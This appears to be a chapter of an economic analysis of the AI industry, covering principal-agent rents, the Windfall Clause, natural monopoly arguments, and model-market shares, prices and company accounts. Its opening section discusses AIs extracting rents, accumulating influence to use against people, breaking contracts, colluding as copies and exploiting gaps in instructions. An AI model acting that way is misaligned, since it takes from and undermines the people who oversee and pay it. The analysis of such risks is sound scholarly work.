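### When the AI earns the rent

So far, the profits have gone to the company, but an AI might also gain something for itself. Economists study a similar situation, the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent who has different interests and whom it can't fully observe. An agency rent is whatever the agent gets beyond the minimum needed to make it do the work.

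Suppose an AI works in exchange for computing power it can use as it likes. Careful work takes $10 worth of effort and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while careless work takes no effort and succeeds 50 percent of the time. The owner sees only whether the work succeeded.

- If the owner pays $25 for success and nothing for failure, careful work earns the AI an average of $22.50, or $12.50 after the cost of effort.
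- Careless work also earns it $12.50 on average, so $25 is the lowest payment that makes careful work worthwhile.
- If the owner could watch the AI work, it would have to pay only $10. The agency rent is therefore $12.50.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson used the research on this problem to argue against Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. He read Christiano as predicting that smarter AIs would extract so much that people ended up far worse off. Hanson replied that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off if all the candidates were more capable.

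This argument depends heavily on competition. Hanson listed conditions that make agents harder to control, including being unusual and being able to coordinate easily. A customer who can choose among many independent AIs can compare their work and replace a greedy one. If one company supplies all the AIs, they are copies that may cooperate with each other, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and the customer gains nothing by switching between them.

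In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research and concluded that it doesn't strongly support either side. Christiano told them that he didn't expect unusually high rents. He feared that AIs would collect ordinary rents, gain influence over time and eventually use it against people. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can extract, but they don't cover what it does with the proceeds.

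Carlier and Davidson expected competition to limit rents, since AIs are easy to copy. They first wrote that agents would certainly get some rents, but softened this after a reader, Wei Dai, asked why competing agents wouldn't bid the rents away. In the example above, agents would do so only if they could pay for the job in advance. An AI that offered to work for $20 instead of $25 would earn more by being careless, so the owner should turn it down. But if better monitoring meant that careless work succeeded only 10 percent of the time, the payment could fall to $12.50 and the rent to $1.25.

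The models fit advanced AI badly in other ways too. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the agent reasoned better than the principal. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out an AI finding a catastrophic option that nobody had thought of. Hanson replied in the comments that people can make this kind of complaint about any theory, and that those who think AI is different should build models to show it.

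The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong made the more basic objection that these models assume someone can enforce the contract. The $25 payment works only if the AI can't take $1,000 of computing power instead. Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement was plausible while AIs were about as smart as people, or if other powerful AIs did the enforcing. They added that people would stop using AIs that broke their contracts, but this is reassuring only if the AIs start breaking them while people can still stop using them.

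Some contracts are also too vague to enforce. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the instructions people give an AI to contracts that leave gaps because nobody can foresee every situation. An AI that exploits such a gap hasn't broken any agreement. Competition helps only if customers can tell that another AI would have behaved better.

### The Windfall Clause

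If one company did end up with enormous profits from AI, it could share them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The share would depend on the company's annual profit relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

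| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of the $2.41 trillion in the second bracket and 20 percent of the $2.32 trillion in the third, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

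The clause depends heavily on a single large winner. If five companies split the same $5 trillion profit equally, each would earn $1 trillion, stay in the 1 percent bracket and owe $7.3 billion. Together they would donate about $37 billion, a thirteenth of what a single company would. Nineteen equal companies would owe nothing. Basing the brackets on the whole industry's profit would fix this. If price competition eliminated the profit, there would be nothing to donate, but customers would already have most of the benefit through lower prices. People who couldn't afford AI even at those prices would benefit from neither the lower prices nor the clause.

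A promise like this has a low expected cost for a company that is unlikely to have to keep it, so the companies most likely to earn very large profits have the most reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that paying $488 billion a year forever has a present value of $65 billion. The expected cost is about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of profits large enough to require those payments, and $13 billion for a company with a 20 percent chance.

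The clause might also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the idea to the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues and found that, when no company is clearly ahead, a clause adopted early can in theory lead every company to take full precautions and raise each company's expected payoff. But the clause would have to take enough of the winner's profit to change what winning is worth. The brackets above take less than 10 percent of the profit in the $5 trillion example and never more than half of any profit. Removing one of Gan's three labs would be equivalent to a 60 percent cut.

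O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that having governments tax the profits might be better overall, but a clause needs only the companies' agreement, and it could send money to countries that have no power to tax the winner. They also worried that companies would find loopholes or break the promise, and a company earning nearly 2 percent of gross world product could afford years of litigation.

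## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A company might earn profits large enough to trigger the Windfall Clause because it has the best AI, or because one company can supply AI more cheaply than several can. Economists call a market with the second property a natural monopoly. If frontier AI is one, today's competition may be temporary, and arguments that assume several lasting rivals may hold for only a few years.

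### The cost condition

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the total more cheaply than two, however the two divide it:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, answering a query costs one cent, and customers send 500 billion queries a year. One firm can serve them all for $6 billion. If two firms split the queries evenly, each would spend $3.5 billion, for a total of $7 billion. The extra $1 billion pays for training a second model that does the same job as the first.

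With costs like these, a second firm always adds the cost of one more training run. AI would therefore meet the definition of a natural monopoly even if training cost only $1 million, as long as buyers saw the two models as identical. The size of the duplicated cost and the number of firms that can earn enough to cover it matter more than whether AI meets the definition.

A market may not be a natural monopoly if a firm's costs rise as it grows. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. Data centers also reach capacity, but the first firm can copy its trained model to a new data center for almost nothing, while a second firm has to train its own.

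### Why AI differs from ordinary software

An extra copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing. If a program costs $1 billion to write and $50 million to distribute, a second firm that writes its own raises the total cost from $1.05 billion to $2.05 billion, an increase of 95 percent. Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for OpenAI around the time of GPT-5 are $1 billion for training and $5 billion for inference, the computing needed to run a trained model. With those figures, a second firm adds only 17 percent, because most of the cost is inference.

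Inference costs also make it harder for a leader to keep rivals out by giving its product away, as Google did with search. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, these costs push AI companies toward charging for heavier use, which lets a newcomer compete on price. Agents strengthen this effect because they use far more tokens per task than chatbots.

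### What pushes toward concentration

Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. If spending keeps tripling each year, a $100 million training run becomes an $8 billion one in four years. As costs rise, a market that stayed the same size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and they couldn't tell whether it would grow faster than training costs.

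They think rising costs contributed to several startups giving up their independence in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff, and paid the company $650 million for a license.

A general-purpose model also creates economies of scope, meaning one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can correct an essay, find a bug and plan a holiday. A rival that wants to sell only one of these services may still have to pay for most of the training, unless it can start from someone else's model.

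Chips and talent reinforce each other. Researchers prefer to work where they can run large experiments alongside other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. Data can also favor early entrants. A study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 percent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software by 2024, so a newcomer may have to pay for text that older companies collected for free.

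User data is a weaker force toward monopoly. Customers' conversations can improve a model and so attract more customers, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider them the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this loop can favor the follower if each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before.

AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of these factors. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could eventually let one lab dominate the market. Unlike the feedback loop from user data, it doesn't require the lab to have customers.

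Korinek and Vipra found both fierce competition and a tendency toward concentration in the market. They compare it to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where companies competed at a loss for years, each hoping to be a survivor, until the one or few that remained began to earn monopoly profits. A price war today is therefore consistent with a monopoly later, but it could also happen if no monopoly were coming.

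It is hard to predict whether frontier AI will become a natural monopoly. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly. GPT-4 was well ahead at the time, but its lead was gone by November 2024.

### Why a bigger market may not have more leaders

If each firm pays the same fixed cost, a bigger market can support more firms. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why bigger markets often don't have more firms. Firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and they can't get the money back if they leave the market. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost. When buyers reward quality, a bigger market makes it worth spending more. His evidence came from food and drink industries in six countries.

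In a simple version of his model, customers spend a total of S a year on the products of N equal firms. Each firm earns S/N² before paying for research. If research costs each firm $10 billion a year regardless of market size, a $90 billion market supports three firms and a $360 billion market supports six.

Now suppose firms choose how much research to do, and making a product 1 percent better takes 3 percent more research. A firm that improves its product by 1 percent while its rivals stand still raises its profit by:

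- 1 percent if there are two firms
- 2.7 percent if there are three
- 4.5 percent if there are four

Firms keep adding research until the next improvement no longer pays for itself. At that point, research takes up 33 percent of each firm's profit before research costs with two firms, 89 percent with three and 150 percent with four. Four firms would lose money, so only three can survive. If the market becomes four times as large, profits and research spending both quadruple, so the percentages stay the same and still only three firms can survive.

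| Customers' annual spending | Firms if research always costs $10 billion | Firms if they choose their research | Research per firm if they choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | 3 | 3 | $9 billion |
| $360 billion | 6 | 3 | $36 billion |
| $1,440 billion | 12 | 3 | $142 billion |

The limit on the number of firms depends on how much more research better quality requires. If doubling quality takes 4 times as much research, the model allows two firms. If it takes 8 times as much, the model allows three, and at 1,000 times it allows six. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, which would put AI near the top of that range.

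But quality in Sutton's model means what buyers will pay for, and a small technical improvement can be worth a lot to them. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 37 percent. Customers might pay several times as much for the second agent, in which case the market would support fewer leaders.

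The number of leading developers has changed little as the market has grown. Korinek and Vipra's top four in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib name the same four in 2026, with some doubt about xAI. The generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, while analysts expected OpenAI alone to take in over $13 billion in 2025.

Sutton's theory also allows any number of smaller firms to follow the leaders. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of them offered the best available quality at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, but the eight include makers of cheap models as well as makers of the most capable ones.

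### The case for early regulation

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the average computing cost of a query would keep falling as a system answered more of them, so one firm could serve everyone most cheaply. He added that the first company in a market gets data from its customers before any competitor can. He conceded that fixed costs in software can be small compared with those of a power grid, so competition in software wastes less.

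In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman went on to argue for intervention. As Goldstein and Salib describe the proposals, governments could regulate AI companies' prices and products as they do with utilities, finance competitors, build a public alternative, or have AI companies share profits with their users. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act early, partly because an established monopolist would have more power to resist regulation.

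The same year, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk published a RAND report on whether the market for AI models meets the conditions for natural monopoly. According to the outline in Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, they considered five conditions: identical products, economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it.

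AI meets these conditions unevenly. Economies of scale and scope are large. Network effects are weak, since one person's chatbot doesn't get much better when a friend starts using it. Products are similar but not identical. A second model isn't pure duplication for a customer who prefers one model for writing and another for code, and that customer may pay for both.

Sunk costs matter most for entry. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* explains that economies of scale alone don't keep newcomers out. The risk of spending money they can't get back is what deters them, as in Baumol's theory. A newcomer that rents its chips risks less if it can get a short contract.

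Like Narechania, the RAND report treated inference as the less significant cost. That was more reasonable before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users and agents began to work for hours at a time.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib argue that frontier AI isn't a natural monopoly because followers can catch up using less computing power than the leader. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. They also point out that the last gains in performance take the most computing power. If doubling performance takes 1,000 times as much computing power, a model 90 percent as good as the leader's takes only about 35 percent as much.

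Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a considerably better model that it had trained for just over $5 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that others can now build on DeepSeek's published methods.

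The estimated trend explains only part of this. If it halved every eight months, GPT-4's cost would have fallen to about $16 million in 21 months, three times what DeepSeek reported. After six months, a follower would still need about 60 percent of the leader's original computing power to train an equally good model. A follower that produces a comparable model within six months for a small fraction of the cost must have another advantage, perhaps distillation or unusually good engineers, or its model must be somewhat weaker.

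How much weaker models limit the leader's market power depends on the task. Goldstein and Salib say a leader can charge monopoly prices only for things that no freely available model can do, and only until a freely available model can do them too. Korinek told TIME that a market with only a few models at the frontier isn't competitive, even if hundreds of others trail behind. Both can be right, because a customer who wants a letter translated can choose from dozens of models, while one who wants to find a new kind of software flaw might have only two to choose from.

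Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matters little now that models improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need good practice problems and automatic ways to check the answers more than they need customers' conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

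Reinforcement learning answers Narechania's point about customer data well, but it needs a lot of computing power and skilled engineers. A newcomer no longer has to match the leader's user base, but it may need as many chips as the leader. User data could also become important again. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an AI that learns an electrician's work by directing a person through a video link.

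#### The value of some market power

Even if AI were a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would advise governments to leave the market alone for now. A company won't spend billions on research if rivals can copy the result at once, so temporary market power can encourage innovation, as patents do. But too little competition removes the pressure to improve. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation in British industries was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Goldstein and Salib think four frontier developers with cheap followers close behind might be near the best level.

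The history of Bell Labs only partly supports the argument that monopoly helps innovation. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, recounts how AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for the research behind semiconductors, lasers and solar cells. But AT&T also kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market because they might hurt its business. In 1956, a legal settlement forced it to license more than 7,800 patents for free, and later inventions outside telecommunications that built on AT&T's work rose by about 15 percent.

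Goldstein and Salib argue that utility-style price regulation would be "a disaster for AI" because it would slow innovation. For anyone worried about a race, that might be the best reason to adopt it. In Gan's model, the danger comes from how fast labs advance capabilities, and the profits that reward innovation are part of the prize labs compete for. Goldstein and Salib sympathize with fears of catastrophe but treat them as separate from market power, whereas the racing models connect the two.

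Companies could also become very powerful without any market power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue. Because competition is fierce, each earns only 1 percent profit, or $100 billion. None would owe anything under the Windfall Clause, because each one's profit would be far below 0.1 percent of world output. Yet together they would do about 6 percent of the world's work, and a dangerous flaw in one company's AI would affect all the work that company's AI was doing.

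### When the leader's AI does the research

Fast following works best when new methods spread. If a leader's own AI discovers better methods and the leader keeps them secret, only the leader's costs fall.

Suppose public research still halves the computing power needed to train a given model every eight months, but secret discoveries halve what the leader needs every four months. After two years, the leader needs 1/64 of the original computing power and a follower needs 1/8, so the follower has to spend eight times as much to train the same model. If both used the same methods, they would need the same amount.

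The argument that followers can always catch up quickly is therefore least convincing in the scenarios that best support the takeover argument. Followers could still catch up through leaks, distillation or their own AI researchers, which would be somewhat worse than the leader's. But distillation requires access to the leader's models, and the OECD warns that giving only selected companies access to the most capable models could favor large incumbents.

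#### How large the fixed cost really is

Goldstein and Salib's cost comparison counts a single training run as the fixed cost. But most research at a frontier developer consists of experiments, failed runs and models the public never sees, and a second developer has to pay for its own. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving customers. If one firm could serve a market for that $7 billion, two firms doing the same research separately would need a total of $12 billion, or 71 percent more. This increase is much closer to that of ordinary software than the 17 percent in the first example was.

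Some of the duplicated research is still useful, because two labs can try different ideas. But each lab also has to earn enough to pay for its research, and cheap imitation makes that harder. Suppose the research for a frontier model costs $10 billion, and the model earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until followers match it. The developer makes $2 billion after paying for the research if followers need six months, but loses $2 billion if they need four. Fast followers keep prices down, but they could also make fewer companies willing to fund frontier research.

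Capital spending has also grown quickly. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By October, Fortune's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone totaled as much as $740 billion.

Only part of AI companies' capital spending is a fixed cost of building models. Data center capacity for serving customers has to grow with the number of customers, whether one company owns it or five do, so spending on it doesn't make the market a natural monopoly. Spending on research does behave like Sutton's endogenous sunk cost, and a company can move the same chips between research and serving customers. High capital spending is therefore weak evidence of a natural monopoly, but better evidence that few companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

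### Chips, chip-making and cloud computing

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to AI models and agree that chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 90 percent in 2023. That share alone gives an HHI of at least 8,100. According to Corrigan, the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) had shares of 31, 24 and 11 percent in early 2024. Together, those shares contribute about 1,660 points to the cloud market's HHI.

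These markets are concentrated for different reasons. Nvidia can spread the cost of designing a chip over millions of copies, and programmers have years of experience with its software. Chip-making requires extremely expensive factories, and manufacturers get better with practice. Chip design and chip-making are both closer to natural monopolies than cloud computing is. A cloud company also benefits from size, but it has to buy more chips and electricity for each new customer. Three huge cloud companies coexist, which suggests that the cost per customer stops falling long before one company serves everyone.

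Nvidia's position may not last either. Google designs its own AI chips, and other companies are trying to enter the market. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, January 2026) still described computing power as the most significant bottleneck in generative AI.

A competitive model market doesn't guarantee low prices if developers depend on one supplier. In the earlier pricing example, a monopolist facing costs of 20 charged 60 and earned 1,600. Suppose the monopolist instead sells chips to five AI developers, which compete until they make no profit. It can charge them 60, and they will charge their customers 60. The model market has an HHI of 2,000 and no markup, but customers still pay the monopoly price and the chip company earns the same 1,600.

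#### Who depends on whom

Suppliers can also ask for more than money. In January 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, partly in cloud computing credits. Corrigan recounts that, in return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, received an exclusive license to use OpenAI's models in its own products, and was to get 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. OpenAI has since won the right to buy computing power elsewhere, which was possible because Microsoft had competitors.

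Google, by contrast, has its own chips, data centers, models and ways to reach customers, so it depends less on other companies. But ownership across layers can also increase competition. The Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that Nvidia's partnership with the cloud company CoreWeave created another rival for Amazon and Microsoft.

For the decisive-advantage argument, the company that controls the chips may matter more than the one with the best model. Suppose five equal labs each rent 20 units of computing power from one cloud company. The cloud company then starts its own lab and gives it half of each lab's units, so the new lab has 50 units and the others have 10 each. Contracts and competition law might prevent this, but the HHI of the model market would have stayed at 2,000 until then.

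A company that only sells chips has little reason to want a single winner, since it earns more when rival developers bid against each other. For the same reason, it would probably oppose an agreement to slow down.

A concentrated supplier could also make such an agreement easier to enforce. A government trying to limit large training runs could monitor the few companies that make or rent out the chips instead of dozens of developers, some of which give their models away. But it would need the cooperation of the countries where those companies operate, and a limit would encourage other countries to build their own supply. China's latest state fund for its chip industry is worth $47.5 billion, according to Korinek and Vipra. A limit on computing power also becomes less restrictive over time. If the computing power needed for a given model keeps halving every eight months, a developer held to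 the same number of chips for two years could train a model that would once have required eight times as many.

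## Prices, market shares and switching in the model market

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the leading seller of language models to businesses. OpenAI's share of companies' spending on these models fell from 50 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). If one company could serve the whole market for frontier models most cheaply, it should eventually pull away from its rivals and keep the customers it wins, but this has not happened so far in the business market.

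These three companies contributed about 2,690 points to the market's HHI in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. The index can stay almost the same while a new company takes the lead, so it is a poor guide to whether a lead will last.

### How the definition changes the answer

Surveys disagree about which company leads. A survey of 150 technical decision-makers by Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, put Anthropic 7 points ahead of OpenAI in mid-2025, measured by companies' use of models in working products. If the shares were simple counts of those 150 people, the lead would have a margin of error of about 12 points. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) notes that Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic.

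About half a year later, another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies and found OpenAI far ahead, with roughly 56 percent of business spending, according to the firm's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that they expected OpenAI's share to be 53 percent in 2026 and Anthropic's to be 18 percent.

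Different samples may explain part of the disagreement. According to heise's *Changing of the guard*, Menlo's figures cover larger US companies and financially successful AI start-ups, and leave out consumer products. A start-up can probably change models more easily than a global bank.

Narrower markets are more concentrated. Anthropic has 54 percent of business use for coding, according to 42neurons's *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*. Anthropic and OpenAI together have 89 percent of AI start-ups' revenue, according to a headline that accompanies The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*, but the start-up category excludes Google.

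| Market | Shares, in percent | HHI of the companies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Business use, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9, DeepSeek 1 | 2,131 |
| Business spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | 2,770 |
| Large companies' spending, forecast for 2026 | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | 3,457 |
| Business use for coding, 2025 | Anthropic 54, OpenAI 21, Google 11 | 3,478 |
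| AI start-ups' revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI 89 together | At least 3,960 |

The missing companies would add fewer than 200 points to any of the first four rows. All five markets are well above 1,800 points, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

A worldwide HHI could be much lower. Suppose the 2025 spending shares applied to two-thirds of world spending and five Chinese developers split the rest equally. The HHI would then be roughly 1,500, and the market would no longer count as highly concentrated.

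OpenAI is strongest in consumer chat. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, while Google's Gemini app had just over 1 billion monthly users, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. An app has at least as many monthly users as weekly ones, so ChatGPT's lead is probably bigger than it looks. But these counts don't give market shares, because many people use both apps. Anthropic depends much less on subscriptions, which brought in 21 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

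Models can also be ranked by the number of tokens they process. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by this measure on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Cheap models have a larger share of tokens than of revenue. If one model handles 90 percent of tokens at $1 per million and another handles 10 percent at $20, the expensive model earns 69 percent of the revenue.

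### Why old capabilities get cheap and new ones don't

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen rapidly. Korinek and Vipra calculate that OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4, or by about half every five and a half months, while improving the model. Buyers who needed only GPT-4's original performance could save even more by switching to a smaller model or a rival's. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold.

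The best models haven't become cheaper in the same way. These are the list prices of models that were at or near the top when they were on sale:

| Date | Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $60 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $75 |
| November 2024 | GPT-4o | $10 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $10 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $50 |

In late 2026, Sacra still listed Fable 5.1 at $50. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster model, cost $10. GPT-4o had cost the same two years earlier, but Sonnet 5.5 could do far more.

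The price of a finished task may have risen even as the price per token fell. A 500-token answer from the original GPT-4 cost 3 cents. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens while working on a program costs $10 at Fable's price.

Old capabilities get cheap because many companies learn to supply them with better methods and cheaper hardware. A new capability has few suppliers, and its price depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. Suppose an older model completes a job 60 percent of the time, a new one completes it 80 percent of the time, and each failure costs the customer $100. The new model is worth $20 more per job. If the older model costs $5 a job, the customer will pay up to $25 for the new one, and if the older model's price falls to 5 cents, the customer will still pay up to $20.05.

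That premium disappears when a rival offers an equally good model, so a developer has to keep replacing its best product. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, points out that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Many customers simply move to the latest Claude and might not have left otherwise, but this reliance on new models still gives Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry. If a model would be the best on the market for six months, releasing it a month late loses a sixth of that time.

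#### What a price cut means

Price cuts are hard to interpret from outside, partly because the cost of each token depends on how full the provider's servers are. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the entire model from memory, but one reading can serve many customers at once. A server that costs $20 an hour and can write 10 million tokens in that time produces a million tokens for $2 when full and $8 when a quarter full. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026) concludes that a lower price could come from better economics or from a subsidy.

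Anthropic's price cuts have been modest. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. This offset about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Sacra describes OpenAI's price cuts for developers as aggressive.

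### Adding a supplier instead of switching

Companies seldom switch model providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 11 percent of business teams changed providers within a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Many companies use more than one provider. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least about 40 percent must have used both.

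OpenAI could lose market share without losing many customers because the market was growing quickly. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about half a year to mid-2025, while OpenAI's share fell from 34 to 25 percent. If those shares applied to spending, OpenAI's sales grew by about three-quarters, from $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, while its rivals won most of the new spending.

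Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used OpenRouter data to study what happens when a developer releases a model. New models gained users rapidly and leveled off within weeks. Some releases mainly brought in new users, while others mainly took users from competing models. Apps commonly used several models at once. Fradkin inferred that models differ enough for developers to keep some pricing power despite rapid progress. However, OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than most companies.

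In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Mert Demirer, Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng estimated how model use responds to price, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. They found short-run elasticities only slightly above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10 percent price cut increases use by about 12 percent, so revenue rises by only 1 percent. A developer looking only a few weeks ahead therefore has little reason to cut its price. The benefit may come later, when a customer decides which model to build its next product on.

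Software that sends each question to a suitable model makes it easier to use several models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes a system, FrugalGPT, that cut costs by up to 98 percent while matching the best model's quality. FrugalGPT tries cheaper models first and passes a question on only if their answers seem unreliable. If a cheap answer costs 1 cent, an expensive one costs $1, and one question in ten needs both, the average cost is 11 cents. The frontier developer loses nine-tenths of the questions but can still charge a high price for the hard ones.

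#### What makes customers move

Price is only one reason companies switch models. In Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, companies that switched most often cited security and safety (46 percent), price (44 percent), performance (42 percent) and expanded capabilities (41 percent). Some leave because their supplier has become a competitor. Sacra relays a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered that market with Claude for Legal.

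Anthropic's contracts do little to stop customers from leaving. Many let customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it could be hurt badly if a few of them cut their use or left.

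Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. They may be locked in, or they may just have found more uses for a product they could easily replace.

In Gan's racing model, the danger depends partly on how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A head start is less valuable in the long run if customers readily add a second supplier, but more valuable if they rebuild their software around the first good agent they find. The surveys don't show which effect is stronger, because a company that keeps its old supplier and gives all its new work to another isn't counted as having switched.

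### What the accounts show

Korinek and Vipra thought prices in late 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. Anthropic's listing documents show a much wider margin in the first half of 2026, when the company had revenue of about $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That is a gross margin of about 85 percent, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

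Research used up most of this margin. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 15 cents on serving customers, 60 cents on research and just under 30 cents on everything else, for an operating loss of about 4 cents. The $9.7 billion research figure probably includes salaries. Kahn describes all of it as computing and infrastructure, but Sacra's numbers imply that Anthropic spent only about $8.9 billion on computing for all purposes in those six months.

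| 2026 | Revenue | Spending on computing | Computing as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

OpenAI is still privately owned and has published nothing as detailed. But Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 suggest that it too was spending far more on computing for research than on serving its customers.

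#### Losses without fierce competition

Anthropic's third-quarter loss doesn't prove that competition drove down its prices. The company had $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. It also spent $5 billion on chips rented at short notice, which cost much more than chips under its long-term contracts.

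Anthropic's net loss is even less informative. It was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange such notes for shares, so the notes became a bigger liability as investors valued the company more highly.

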